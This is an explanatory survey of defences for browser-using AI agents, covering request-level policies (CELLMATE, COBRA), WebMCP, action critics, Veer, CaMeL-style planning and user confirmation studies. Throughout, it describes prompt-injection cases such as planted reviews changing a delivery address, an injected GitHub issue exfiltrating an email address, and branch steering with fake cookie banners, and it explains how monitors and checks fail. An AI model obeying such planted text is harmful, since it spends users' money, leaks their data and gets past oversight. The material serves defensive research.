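If software blocks an unwanted change of address before it reaches the shop, nobody has to undo it, but the software must pick out the one request that changes the address from the hundreds sent in a shopping session. CELLMATE (Meng et al., December 2025, since revised) identifies that request using a list of what each request to a website does.

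### The semantic gap

Rules about clicks tend to fail because of the semantic gap between a click and its effect. Meng and colleagues give the example of a rule that lets the agent click only at (246, 1023). The element at that point depends on the website, the state of the page and the screen resolution.

Rules about button labels work only slightly better. A harness could block any click on a button marked "Delete", but the agent might use a keyboard shortcut, a bin icon with no text, or a menu that the rule's author never saw. There are usually too many ways to cause an effect to list them all.

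Other software has a layer where actions already have names. An Android app must request access to the user's contacts from the operating system, which can deny it. The web has something similar in HTTP, the protocol browsers use to communicate with servers. An HTTP request has a method, an address and sometimes a body that carries data. GET normally fetches something, and POST normally submits something.

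For example, an agent using the programming site GitLab might add an SSH key, a credential that lets a computer access code without a password. When it does, the browser sends a POST request to /-/user_settings/ssh_keys. The request is the same whether the agent clicks a button, presses Enter or runs a script on the page. GitLab's server adds the key only if it receives the request, so blocking the request prevents the effect.

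The HTTP method alone doesn't separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Fetching some links with GET changes the user's account, while many POST requests change nothing the user would care about. The enforcer therefore needs site-specific rules for what a request to each address does.

### CELLMATE's sitemap and policies

Meng and colleagues call their list an agent sitemap, after the file that lists a website's pages for search engines. Each entry describes a request by its method, address and, if necessary, body. It also gives the action a name, such as ViewCart or PlaceOrder, and a short description. An entry can also specify a value that a rule may use, such as the order total, and where the software can find it.

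Policies are rules about these named actions. A policy can allow an action, deny it, or allow it on a condition. For the coffee maker, the sitemap and the policies together might look like this:

| Request to https://shop.example | Named action | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| GET /products/* | ViewProduct | Allow |
| POST /cart | UpdateCart | Allow |
| POST /checkout/place-order | PlaceOrder | Allow once, if the total is $50 or less |
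| POST /account/addresses | ChangeAddress | Deny |
| POST /subscriptions | StartSubscription | Deny |

These rules would stop the attack that uses a planted review to make the agent replace the saved address. The agent could fill in the form and press "Save", but the shop would never receive the new address.

CELLMATE applies such rules in four steps:

1. The website publishes its sitemap. The website, an employer's administrator or a trusted third party writes a set of policies for it.
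2. A language model picks the policies that the user's task needs, and the user confirms or edits them.
3. CELLMATE turns the chosen policies into a lookup table of requests and decisions.
4. A browser extension intercepts each request from the agent's session, looks it up, and lets it through, blocks it or runs a short function to test the condition.

Once the user has confirmed the policies, nothing on a page can change them. The extension blocks any sitemap action that no chosen policy allows, and it blocks all requests to other domains. Meng and colleagues discuss a real attack on OpenAI's Operator in which the user asked the agent to investigate a GitHub issue. Text in the issue told the agent to collect the user's private email address from the website Hacker News and send it to the attacker. The user named only GitHub in the task, so CELLMATE would block requests to both Hacker News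 and the attacker's server.

A policy that denies requests by default needs exceptions, because pages load images and scripts from other servers. The sample policy for Amazon permits four additional groups of domains, one of which belongs to Amazon's advertising system. CELLMATE apparently does not sort requests to these domains into named actions, so whoever writes the list has to trust the domains.

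A browser extension that checks requests is easy to install and works with any agent that uses the browser, but another extension with similar powers could interfere with it. A network proxy or firewall would be harder to bypass, though it might also affect traffic unrelated to the agent. Building the check into the browser would give the strongest control, but only a browser company could offer that to ordinary users. In every case, the agent must not be able to change the browser's settings or use its developer tools.

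### The $50 limit

A condition on price is harder to enforce than a plain ban, because Amazon's order request does not include the total. The extension has to get it from the checkout page. The sitemap entry for PlaceOrder points to the fourth line of the order summary, and a small script monitors that line and reports its value. The browser discards the checkout page before it sends the order request, so the extension also has to store the last value reported.

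If Amazon added a line above the total, perhaps for a gift card, the extension could compare the wrong figure with $50. Meng and colleagues recommend that developers attach a permanent label to the total, so the sitemap can refer to the label instead of its position on the page.

Even with the right figure, a price limit does not limit how much the agent spends. An agent with a limit of $50 could place two orders of $49 each. Both pass the test, and the user pays $98. CELLMATE can prevent this by counting the order requests that have already gone through. If *t* is the total of the current order and *n* is that count, the rule becomes:

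allow PlaceOrder if *t* ≤ 50 and *n* < 1

The second order now fails, because *n* is 1. A user who wants several orders can raise the maximum count to *k*, which limits total spending to $50 × *k*. The extension saves the counter in its local storage. The counter tracks requests rather than completed purchases, so if the bank declines the agent's first payment, the agent has presumably used up its only attempt.

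The extension's recorded total can also be out of date. Suppose the cart holds one $48 coffee maker and the agent changes the quantity to two. If it presses "Place order" before the page has recalculated the total, the extension still has $48 on record and allows an order that costs $96. Amazon avoids this by disabling the checkout button until the new total appears. For sites that don't, Meng and colleagues put a small program between the agent and the browser that slows rapid changes so that the page has time to update. They describe this as an interim measure, since only the website can determine for certain when an update has finished.

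### The GitLab case study

CELLMATE's developers tested it on the GitLab half of the WASP benchmark, whose planted instructions are fairly weak. When they reran the benchmark without CELLMATE, under 17% of attacks succeeded end to end against OpenAI's o1, and under 7% against the four other models they tried. A defence could therefore seem effective only because the model ignored the attack.

A test of CELLMATE replaced the model with 12 scripts, one for each of WASP's attacker goals on GitLab, that carry out the attacker's steps directly in the browser. They attempt actions such as deleting projects, stealing access tokens, registering the attacker's SSH key and adding the attacker as a collaborator. Each script behaves like an agent that the attacker controls completely, and CELLMATE blocked all 12.

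As in the SPIDES tests, the result does not depend on how persuasive the attacker's text is. But the test covered only one website and two user tasks, commenting on an issue and upvoting it. The researchers built the sitemap of 51 actions by hand. Every attack needed an action that the policies did not allow, and the researchers left out WASP's attacks on Reddit, most of which post harmful text through an ordinary comment that the policies would permit. The case study also did not measure how often CELLMATE interferes with legitimate work on a range of sites.

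The extension slowed browsing slightly. The researchers timed a sequence of 11 page navigations on GitLab, 30 times for each size of sitemap:

| Sitemap entries | Average time | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| CELLMATE off | 13.93 seconds | |
| 100 | 14.94 seconds | 7.25% |
| 200 | 15.35 seconds | 10.10% |
| 300 | 16.02 seconds | 15.0% |

GitLab documents about 190 operations for outside programs, so the middle figure is probably the closest to a full sitemap. The delay is 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per navigation, which a user would rarely notice compared with the time the model takes to choose each action.

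### How much the sitemap contributes

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents COBRA, an agent that writes its plan before it reads any untrusted page and sends its web requests through a modified version of CELLMATE's interceptor. If a website has no sitemap, COBRA can check only which host a request goes to.

The researchers tested COBRA on 19 WASP attacks that each need a forbidden request. Without sitemaps, COBRA stopped the five that contacted another domain, but the 14 that stayed on the permitted site succeeded. With sitemaps for GitLab and Reddit, it stopped all 19, and the legitimate tasks still worked. In one attack, the user had asked for a comment on a GitLab issue, and the planted text tried to add a deploy key, which gives a machine access to a project's code. Both requests went to the same host, so checking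 the host could not distinguish them. Two other attacks in the set depended on the wording of a permitted comment, which the researchers considered beyond what request checks can control.

COBRA also changes its permissions during a task, whereas CELLMATE keeps the same ones for the whole session. Suppose the plan for the coffee maker has two branches, one that buys the machine if it costs at most $50 and one that only saves it to a wish list. COBRA would permit the order request only in the first branch. In ten tests, an attack tried to use a permission after the agent had left the branch that granted it. None succeeded against the full system, but all ten did when the researchers turned off the expiry of permissions. COBRA blocked legitimate actions in 4 of 138 attack-free runs, always where it had combined rules from several nested branches.

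COBRA has no equivalent of CELLMATE's counter, so it could allow a second order if both orders meet the conditions. Even without an attacker, a plan with a fallback may place an order again if the shop accepts the first one but its confirmation gets lost. Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not test it.

### Effects that a request hides

A check on HTTP requests misses side effects caused through other protocols. Many websites use WebSockets, which keep a connection open so that the browser and server can exchange messages continuously. A shared document editor might send each edit this way. CELLMATE does not inspect these messages, which are often in a format that only the website's own code can parse. If the agent can also use desktop programs, it might send email through a program that uses SMTP, a separate mail protocol that COBRA's HTTP check does not cover.

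One request can also have several effects. If the shop's order form has a box for saving a new address and another for monthly deliveries, the request that places the order can also change the address and start a subscription. Banning the ChangeAddress and StartSubscription requests would not prevent this, because the agent never sends them. The sitemap would have to describe the individual fields of the order request, so that a policy could require both boxes to be empty.

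Some websites send nearly every operation to a single address and put the operation's name in the request body. GraphQL, a common system for fetching and changing data, usually works this way. A sitemap entry that matches only the address would treat viewing a product and closing the account as the same action. CELLMATE's entries can also match the body, but whoever writes them has to know what to look for there.

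The opposite problem is a request that carries too little information, such as an order that lists item numbers without a price. COBRA then has to have a model read the price from the screen, and the model might confuse it with a figure in an advert or a customer review. Zingrillo and colleagues conclude that COBRA cannot reliably enforce a spending limit on such a site. CELLMATE reads a fixed element of the page, which is harder to fool because a review would not normally appear inside the order summary, but it relies on the website to keep the sitemap accurate.

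### Missing and incomplete sitemaps

An incomplete sitemap causes different problems in the two systems. Meng and colleagues write that CELLMATE then falls back to the status quo, so an action the developers forgot to list has no more protection than it has today. COBRA treats an approved sitemap as a closed list and rejects everything else. It therefore blocks a forgotten "Delete account" request, but it also blocks a forgotten "Apply voucher" request, which can stop the purchase. As with lists of permitted changes, the closed list is the safer default for an account that matters.

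Few websites publish anything of this kind. Meng and colleagues expect that to change because developers want to protect their users and already maintain similar files, such as robots.txt. They compare the effort to writing documentation for programmers. Their expectation seems plausible for GitLab, whose users are often programmers and whose code already lists its requests and what handles them. It is much less plausible for Amazon, their main example. Amazon has gone to court to keep one shopping agent out of its customers' accounts and has blocked another, so it has little reason to help agents work there safely. Zingrillo and colleagues add that sites funded by advertising may prefer human visitors, and that some owners may not want to reveal their operations.

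Outsiders could write the sitemaps instead. Volunteers already maintain EasyList, the list of filters behind many ad blockers, and Meng and colleagues suggest that a similar group could maintain policies and sitemaps. Zingrillo and colleagues built MESA, a tool that drafts a sitemap by crawling a website, recording its forms and links, and having a model propose the list of actions. Without human corrections, the drafts contained every operation needed for 18 of 25 tasks on live websites and 18 of 26 tasks on a test copy of Reddit. COBRA completed 11 of those 18 live-site tasks when it checked only hosts, and 10 of the same 11 when it used MESA's sitemaps.

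The drafts cover roughly 70% of tasks, which measures usefulness more than safety. A crawler may miss a rarely used settings page, and it has to log in to find the actions that matter most. The website can also change any of these actions without notice. COBRA handles changes by asking the user to approve each sitemap, storing a fingerprint of the approved version, and asking again if even a description changes. Few shoppers would read a list of 200 requests once, let alone after every update, so approving sitemaps probably falls to an employer's administrator or a paid service.

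### WebMCP

Websites may have a stronger motive to describe themselves to agents if doing so brings them business. WebMCP is a proposed browser feature that lets a page offer its functions to agents as tools. These tools follow the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside services. Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP* gives "checkout" and "filter_results" as examples of tools a shop might offer.

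A tool has a name, a description and a list of the inputs it accepts. Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP* uses an appointment page as an example. Without WebMCP, an agent has to find the right slot and button among more than 40 page elements. With WebMCP, the agent calls a tool named bookSlot and supplies a date, time, name and email address. The browser passes the call to the page's own code, which makes the booking under the user's existing login.

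WebMCP lets a website narrow the semantic gap by offering named tools, because a rule about a call to bookSlot is far easier to write than a rule about a click. But Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026) states that the feature "doesn't prevent an agent from interacting with the site's other controls", so an agent that may not call a tool named changeAddress can still open the settings page and type a new address. To restrict the agent to the tools, the harness would have to forbid clicking and typing on the site. The agent could then do only what the site had chosen to offer as tools.

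A tool's name also doesn't guarantee what its code does. Zingrillo and colleagues tested COBRA on 1,223 attacks from MCPTox, a benchmark of malicious MCP tools. It stopped all 1,210 attacks that changed which tool the agent called or the inputs the agent gave it. COBRA could not detect the other 13 because the harmful call was identical to the legitimate one and only what the server did next was different. WebMCP may have an advantage here because its tools run inside the page. A CELLMATE-style extension should still see the requests they send from the browser and could block a bookSlot tool's request to change the user's password.

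Google's security guidance for agents that use WebMCP, from Chrome for Developers (2026), focuses on two threats. A malicious site can hide instructions in a tool's name or description, and an honest site's tool can return text that an attacker wrote, such as a user comment. For fixed limits, the guidance recommends restricting the agent to origins relevant to the task, asking the user to confirm actions, and rejecting tool results above a set length. Agents should also assume that a tool changes something unless the site has clearly marked it as read-only. Because the site sets that mark itself, it is useful only if the site is honest.

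The guidance also includes defences that depend on a model's judgement. Developers can wrap a tool's output in special marks or encode it so that the model treats it as data, run a classifier over it to look for planted instructions, and have a second model compare each planned call with the user's request. Chrome for Developers warns that no safety measure inside a model can guarantee protection, which is a good reason to keep the fixed limits even when these defences seem to work.

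WebMCP is still experimental. Its draft, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, is not a W3C standard or on the track to become one. Chrome and Edge offer it as an origin trial, which lets registered websites test an unfinished feature with real visitors. According to an unofficial guide, *WebMCP*, ChatGPT's desktop app supported it by early November 2026 and Brave had an experimental version, while the developers of Firefox and Safari were still discussing their positions.

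The draft includes a function that would let a tool pause and ask the user a question. This is the part of the draft that matters most for side effects, but it is among the least finished. Nabors (2026), in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*, points out that the draft does not yet define how the function should work, and that the working group has not settled how to handle consent.

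Nabors also explains why some shops are more enthusiastic than others. Shopify's merchants gain when an agent can buy from them easily, and the company is exploring WebMCP with OpenAI. Amazon has less to gain because an agent would skip its adverts. Shops may therefore build good tools for "add to cart" and "check out" well before anyone describes the requests that change an address or cancel an account. An agent sitemap needs to include those requests to be useful.

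### ClawBench and the final request

Even if a website offers neither a sitemap nor tools, a person can still identify the one request that completes a particular task. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this to test agents safely on real websites. Its 153 tasks on 144 live platforms include placing orders, booking appointments and applying for jobs. The researchers wanted agents to face real login pages and forms without buying anything.

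For each task, a person works through the website to find the request that would submit the order or application, then records its method, its URL pattern and the fields it must contain. When an agent attempts the task, software connected to the browser monitors outgoing traffic. It copies and blocks any request that matches the record and lets all others through. An evaluator can then compare the copy with what the user asked for.

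On the 153 human runs, the software blocked the final request every time and never blocked ordinary navigation. Agents set it off in only 111 of 1,224 runs, mostly because they failed earlier in the task. The researchers also examined the requests that it had let through. There were 177,687 that used POST or another method meant for changes, and they broke down as follows:

| Kind of request | Share |
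|---|---|
| Tracking and advertising by third parties | 57.1% |
| Bot checks and GraphQL requests that only read data | 41.5% |
| Logging in | 0.7% |
| Cart and session state | 0.2% |
| Checking form entries | 0.2% |
| Words such as "submit", "checkout" or "payment" in the request | 0.26% |

The researchers inspected the 464 requests in the last group by hand and found price quotes, payment forms loading and preliminary checkout messages, but no completed purchase or other irreversible step. A rule that blocked every POST request would therefore break most websites while stopping almost nothing harmful, and a rule that looked for the word "checkout" would raise hundreds of false alarms.

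Even a carefully chosen pattern can match the wrong request. In one run, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was buying skincare products from the shop Soko Glam, the interceptor reacted to a preliminary checkout request in which the address, city and phone number were still empty. The agent had not finished typing the address or placed the order. A benchmark judge can correct such an error by looking at the rest of the run, but in everyday use it could block a purchase halfway through.

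Zhang and colleagues call the protection a "task-scoped safety envelope". They excluded tasks it could not cover, including those with uncontrolled changes to account settings, several irreversible steps, or real payments that offered no safe point to intervene. A change to the saved delivery address is one such account change, so this method would not protect the coffee-maker purchase from the planted review unless somebody had also recorded the address request.

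A harness could adapt the method to the order itself by holding the final request until it has checked the contents against the specification. This is more secure than stopping the agent before it presses "Place order", because a hijacked agent that finds another button or runs a script still has to send the same request. It also takes much less work than a sitemap. A company that orders from three suppliers could record three requests in an afternoon, though it would have to record a supplier's request again whenever that supplier redesigned its checkout.

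## Checking an action's consequences before it is carried out

A harness that holds an order request still has to decide whether to release it. The harness can use a fixed rule if somebody has described the request in advance, but few websites have such descriptions. The alternative is to predict the action's outcome, usually with a model, and compare it with what the user asked for. A model that reads the page will notice more than one that doesn't, but an attacker can also mislead it more easily.

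### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Chrome's User Alignment Critic is a second model, built with Gemini, that reviews each action after the planner has chosen it. In Parker's description, the review has four steps:

1. The planner, which reads web pages, proposes an action, such as adding a T-shirt to the cart.
2. The critic receives metadata about the action but none of the page's unfiltered content.
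3. It approves the action if it serves the user's goal and vetoes it otherwise.
4. After a veto, the critic gives the planner feedback, and the planner tries something else. If it keeps failing, it can return control to the user.

Text planted on a page can't reach the critic directly, just as it can't directly reach the gating function for origins. But Parker doesn't list what the metadata contains. If it includes a button's label, an attacker who controls the page also controls part of the critic's input.

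The critic's limited input also leaves out information it needs. Suppose the coffee-maker shop's checkout page has a pre-ticked box for monthly coffee deliveries. The planner proposes clicking "Place order", which matches what the user asked for. The critic has no obvious reason to veto the click, and the user ends up with a subscription.

In August 2026, Berschadski described the critic as part of Chrome's auto browse feature. Chrome also runs a classifier that checks each page for prompt injection while the planner is working. The classifier covers some of what the critic can't access, but it wouldn't detect a ticked box, because the box contains no instructions.

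### Veer: correcting the page first

Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Before Acting, Change the State*, designed a system called Veer for cases like the ticked box, where the right action has the wrong result because of the state the page is in. Such boxes are a common dark pattern, a page design that steers people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In the coffee-maker purchase, Veer would work roughly like this:

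1. It extracts from the user's request what the user has authorised: buying one coffee maker for under $50. Each entry has to quote the request word for word, and nothing on a website can add to the list later.
2. The agent proposes clicking "Place order". Veer collects the relevant state from the current page and from its record of earlier ones, and finds the ticked box.
3. It predicts that the click would place the order and start a subscription. The user authorised only the order, so Veer holds the click. If it had been uncertain, it would have looked for more evidence, and it would still have held the click if it found none.
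4. It sets an objective with three parts: the state causing the problem (the ticked box), the state to reach (the box unticked), and what to preserve (the coffee maker in the cart).
5. It plans every corrective click before making any of them, because experimenting on the live page could change the account. Here one click is enough. Other corrections need several, such as turning off two settings and then saving.
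6. After each click, it checks that the page changed as expected. If not, it makes a new plan for the same objective.
7. It returns control to the agent, which continues from the corrected page.

If the subscription discount brought a $54 machine down to $48.60, unticking the box puts the price back over the limit. Veer should then hold the order again. No click on the page will fix the price, so the agent has to find a cheaper machine or give up.

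Yang and colleagues tested Veer on two benchmarks. TrickyArena has 88 test cases with one dark pattern and 68 with several, on shopping, news, music and health sites. WebDecept combines 45 shopping tasks with seven kinds of deception. They compared Veer with six other defences, all using GPT-5.6 Luna. Among these defences, ICP puts a standing warning about deceptive pages in the agent's prompt, and VIGIL reviews each action and returns rejected ones to the agent. SafePred predicts an action's consequences and asks the agent to replan if they look risky. A run counts as a safe completion only if the agent finishes the task and no dark pattern succeeds.

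| Defence | Dark pattern succeeded, TrickyArena (single) | Safe completion, TrickyArena (single) | Dark pattern succeeded, WebDecept | Safe completion, WebDecept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 60.2% | 37.5% | 28.6% |
| ICP | 17.0% | 69.3% | 26.7% | 31.7% |
| VIGIL | 15.9% | 59.1% | 9.5% | 5.4% |
| SafePred | 28.4% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 38.7% |
| Veer | 4.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% | 41.0% |

Veer safely completed 67.6% of the TrickyArena cases with several dark patterns, compared with 42.6% for the next best defence. In the WebDecept scenario closest to the ticked box, the shop slips a donation into the cart. The unprotected agent paid for the donation in 37 of 45 runs, and the agent with Veer never did.

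Most of Veer's benefit comes from correcting the page. When Veer blocked bad actions without fixing their cause, safe completion on the single-pattern cases fell from 85.2% to 50.0%, because many tasks stopped. On WebDecept, Veer's lead over SafePred is small. Excluding the two of seven scenarios that have no defined safe way to finish, Veer scores 57.3% and SafePred 54.2%, although the dark pattern still succeeded in a fifth of SafePred's runs on those five scenarios.

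Veer can't correct what the page doesn't show, such as a loyalty scheme that the shop's server adds silently. It also reads the untrusted text that Chrome keeps from its critic. A planted review might lead it to treat the ticked box as harmless, even though the review can't expand what the user authorised. The tests covered deceptive page designs but not planted instructions, so they don't show how well Veer would resist such a review. Since Veer does its own clicking, any limits on the agent should apply to Veer too.

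### Plans fixed before the agent reads a page

In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, in which a model writes the whole plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, so an attacker can't influence the plan. CaMeL builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to separate the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted content. Google cites both as partial inspiration for its critic.

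*CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describes three components. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, like the one in SPIDES, extracts facts such as a date or an address from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the interpreter stores each extracted fact as a variable, with tags that determine what the program may do with it, and checks the security policy before each call. If an email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the quarantined model may return a wrong address, but it can't add a forwarding step to the program.

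CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). But AgentDojo's tools have names like send_email, which makes planning and writing policies much easier than on a web page.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to agents that click and type. The planner never sees the screen, so it has to anticipate what might appear there. A plan for the coffee maker might be to look for a cookie banner, close it if there is one, find the search box, and try the menu if there is no search box. At each branch, a quarantined model describes the screen, and another model call answers a yes-or-no question about the description. The interpreter then follows the matching branch. These plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52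 lines and about 4 branches for AgentDojo.

Planning without seeing the screen greatly reduces performance. Of the 109 tasks in the OSWorld desktop benchmark that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved without protection, the protected system, CaMeL-NOVA, solved 62 (57%) within five attempts, but only 31 on the first attempt. Retrying is harmless on a benchmark, but on a real shopping site a failed attempt may already have placed an order.

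An attacker can also exploit the branches in a plan. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie banner inside an advert. The plan included closing any cookie banner, so the agent clicked on the advert and went to the attacker's site without departing from the plan. The researchers call this branch steering. As a defence, they compared the model's view of the page with the page's underlying structure. This exposed simple adverts because the structure labelled them "Advertisement", but it failed on adverts that could replace that label.

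### What COBRA adds and costs

COBRA, described in the previous section, is a response to branch steering. Its branch permissions can also limit the values in a request. If the active branch permits only $40 in the price field, COBRA blocks a request with $80 in that field.

To test COBRA, Zingrillo and colleagues built STEER-Bench, a set of 101 tasks that range from bank transfers to changes in medication doses. They could also run 74 of its 199 attacks on other agents. Of those 74, 67 succeeded against an ordinary agent and 65 against CaMeL-NOVA, so a fixed plan alone gave almost no protection. COBRA blocked all 199 attacks, including these 74. The same team designed the attacks and the defence, which makes a perfect score less surprising. But most of the attacks were real tests, since 174 of the 199 succeeded when the researchers switched off the protection that each one targeted.

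COBRA doesn't check whether a branch's condition is true, so an advert that makes the model misread the price can still steer it into the branch that buys the machine. The order then goes through unless the request itself breaks a limit. A model also writes the limits. Of 30 model-written sets that the researchers compared with their own, 28 gave the right decision in every test, one blocked something the user had authorised, and one allowed something the user had not authorised.

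One set of tests applies to the coffee maker order, which should go to the address saved in the account. When told to send an order to a saved address, COBRA asked the user to supply the address, because an attacker could have changed the saved one. In 11 tasks of this kind without an attack, COBRA finished 10 when a simulated user supplied the missing value. When the user told it to use the value on file, it finished none and stopped safely each time. This caution protects against the planted review that replaces the saved address, but the user has to type an address that the shop already has.

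The cost in ordinary performance shows up most clearly when the same model runs with and without COBRA. These are the shares of 361 tasks on OSWorld-MCP, a version of OSWorld with extra tools, that each system completed within five attempts:

| Model | Ordinary agent | COBRA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.0% | 38.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.1% | 25.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, with GPT-5 as COBRA's planner | 23.5% | 36.8% |

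The gain in the last row comes from giving a small model a much stronger planner, so it doesn't show that the limits have no effect on performance. The difference between COBRA and the ordinary agent also varies by program. With Claude Sonnet 5, COBRA completed 14 of 47 spreadsheet tasks, compared with 35 for the ordinary agent, and 15 of 46 Chrome tasks, compared with 20. In the code editor VS Code, COBRA did better, completing 18 of 23 tasks compared with 14. Perhaps a planner that can't see the screen can predict an editor's menus more easily than the contents of a spreadsheet.

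Better planning recovers some of this loss. With GPT-5 as the planner, generating five plans and merging them into one raised COBRA's first-attempt completions from 78 to 105 of the 361 tasks. Newer models would probably narrow the gap further.

### Asking the user before the action

A person can also judge the consequences. Chrome asks the user to confirm actions involving sensitive sites, sign-ins and payments. It identifies banking and medical sites by checking the address against a fixed list. There is no complete list of payments, messages and other consequential actions, so for these the agent "will try to pause", in Parker's words. If the agent fails to recognise a payment, the user isn't asked to confirm it.

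A confirmation is also useless if it describes the wrong action. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, give the example of a page whose "Save draft" button transfers 5,000 to a stranger. A prompt based on the button's label would ask the user to approve saving a draft. Their prompt instead takes the recipient and the amount from the form the browser is about to submit. It appears in the browser's own interface, where the page can't alter it, and its most prominent button is "Deny". When the request goes out, the browser compares it with what the user approved, in case the page has since changed the recipient.

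In 24 test scenarios, attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time without this card, depending on the model, and never with it. Agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks. A simulated user read every card carefully and made the decisions, so the zero success rate applies only to attacks that a careful reader would catch.

The published design would also miss the coffee subscription. It extracts the recipient, the amount and any uploaded file, so the card would show a $48 order but not the ticked box. It also warns about any amount the user didn't mention. Since the user said "under $50", a legitimate $48 order would probably trigger the warning.

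Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what real people do with better information. In one example, a user lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only. The agent asks to send a file called report.csv to the auditor, which looks fine unless one knows that it copied raw invoice rows into the file several steps earlier. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four prompts:

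| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The action, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, because the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

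They would probably do worse in everyday use, where nearly every request is harmless. The best evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task and one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, a model that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

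Anthropic has an interest in this result because it was about to make the check its default, and testers may take less care in a test environment than with their own files. But neither point easily explains the decline within a session. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that a system that asks the user more often can be less safe. Asking once, just before the order goes through, therefore makes more sense than asking at every click. The prompt should show the total, the delivery address and any recurring charge.

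### Fixed rules, model checks and their errors

A fixed rule always makes the same decision given the same facts, so persuasive text can't get a $60 purchase past a $50 limit. But if the rule reads the wrong line of the order summary, it will repeat that mistake on every order until somebody corrects it. A model check can catch a problem that nobody listed, such as the ticked box, but its mistakes are harder to predict, and an attacker can keep rewording the page until one attempt gets past the check.

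Both kinds of check can block a harmless action or let a harmful one through. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the cost of stopping it needlessly. Stopping the action is worthwhile when:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

Suppose a needless stop costs the user $1 of time. For a $400 purchase that can't be returned, stopping makes sense if the chance of harm is above about 1 in 400. For a $5 purchase, the chance has to be above 1 in 6. A check should therefore be much stricter about payments and sent messages than about clicks that the user can undo.

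The harm from a needless stop depends on what happens next. Chrome's planner can try another route after a veto, and Anthropic's check usually lets the agent do the same. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Anthropic's system returns to manual approval. A needless stop is worse at the checkout because it can leave an order half-finished.

Because harmful actions are rare, even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports earlier error rates for Anthropic's check, which wrongly flagged 0.4% of real traffic and missed 17% of overeager actions. If 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, a check with those rates flags about 8 of the harmful ones and 40 harmless ones. A person who reviews only the flagged actions has 48 to review instead of 10,000, but five out of six are false alarms.

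Having a person review the actions the model allows adds less protection than one might expect. In Anthropic's experiment, testers had refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed. Where a fixed rule is possible, it is a better second check, because text that fools a model has no effect on a spending limit. For the coffee maker, fixed rules can cover the price, the number of orders and the delivery address, and a model can look for ticked boxes and other surprises on the page.

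## Turning a user's request into a specification

Someone has to write the fixed rules for price, number of orders and delivery address before software can enforce them. The user's request, "buy a coffee maker under $50 from https://shop.example", gives a product, a price limit and a shop. It doesn't mention the address or rule out a subscription, because few people would think to.

An Android developer chooses an app's permissions from a list that the platform's designers wrote, and does so once for everyone who installs the app. A browser agent's task has no developer to make that choice, as Meng and colleagues point out. Employers have long had a similar problem with staff. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), they settled for permissions by job role because nobody could reset a person's access for every task. But an agent's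 task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when the task begins.

### Who could write it

There are five plausible authors, and each lacks something:

| Author | What they know | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| User | The goal and the budget | Doesn't know which actions a purchase involves |
| Website | What each request to its server does | Has its own sales to protect, or doesn't want agents at all |
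| Employer | Company rules and which accounts are sensitive | Can't foresee each task |
| Browser vendor | How to enforce a limit on any site | Often sells the agent too |
| AI model | The request, and a good deal about common websites | Makes mistakes, and planted text can mislead it |

Participants in a November 2025 discussion at W3C, the web's main standards organisation, disagreed most about the website's role. The minutes, *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), record a proposal that sites mark their sensitive or untrusted content. A developer objected that a publisher who dislikes agents would mark all its articles as untrusted and all its adverts as trusted. Another participant imagined a shop that labels its real price unsafe and offers agents a "safe" button at a higher price. The best argument for the marks was that attackers will find a site's sensitive controls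 anyway, so pointing them out helps defenders more. That seems right for a button that closes an account, but not for a price. Websites are therefore a good source of information about what a request does, but not about what the user should allow.

The browser vendor's interests got less attention, although one participant worried about agents that serve the company controlling them. Researchers have mostly not addressed this worry. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and found only one that accounts for users who don't want the agent's provider to see their private data.

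A participant at the W3C meeting suggested an "outer envelope" of fixed limits, such as which sites an agent may act on and where it may paste data, with softer checks inside it. A critic replied that a shop could still persuade the agent to buy a slightly more expensive product, and that a trick that works on one copy of a model works on every copy. But the envelope caps this loss. Wasting $14 by buying a $49 coffee maker when a $35 one would do is much less worrying than letting a shop read the user's email.

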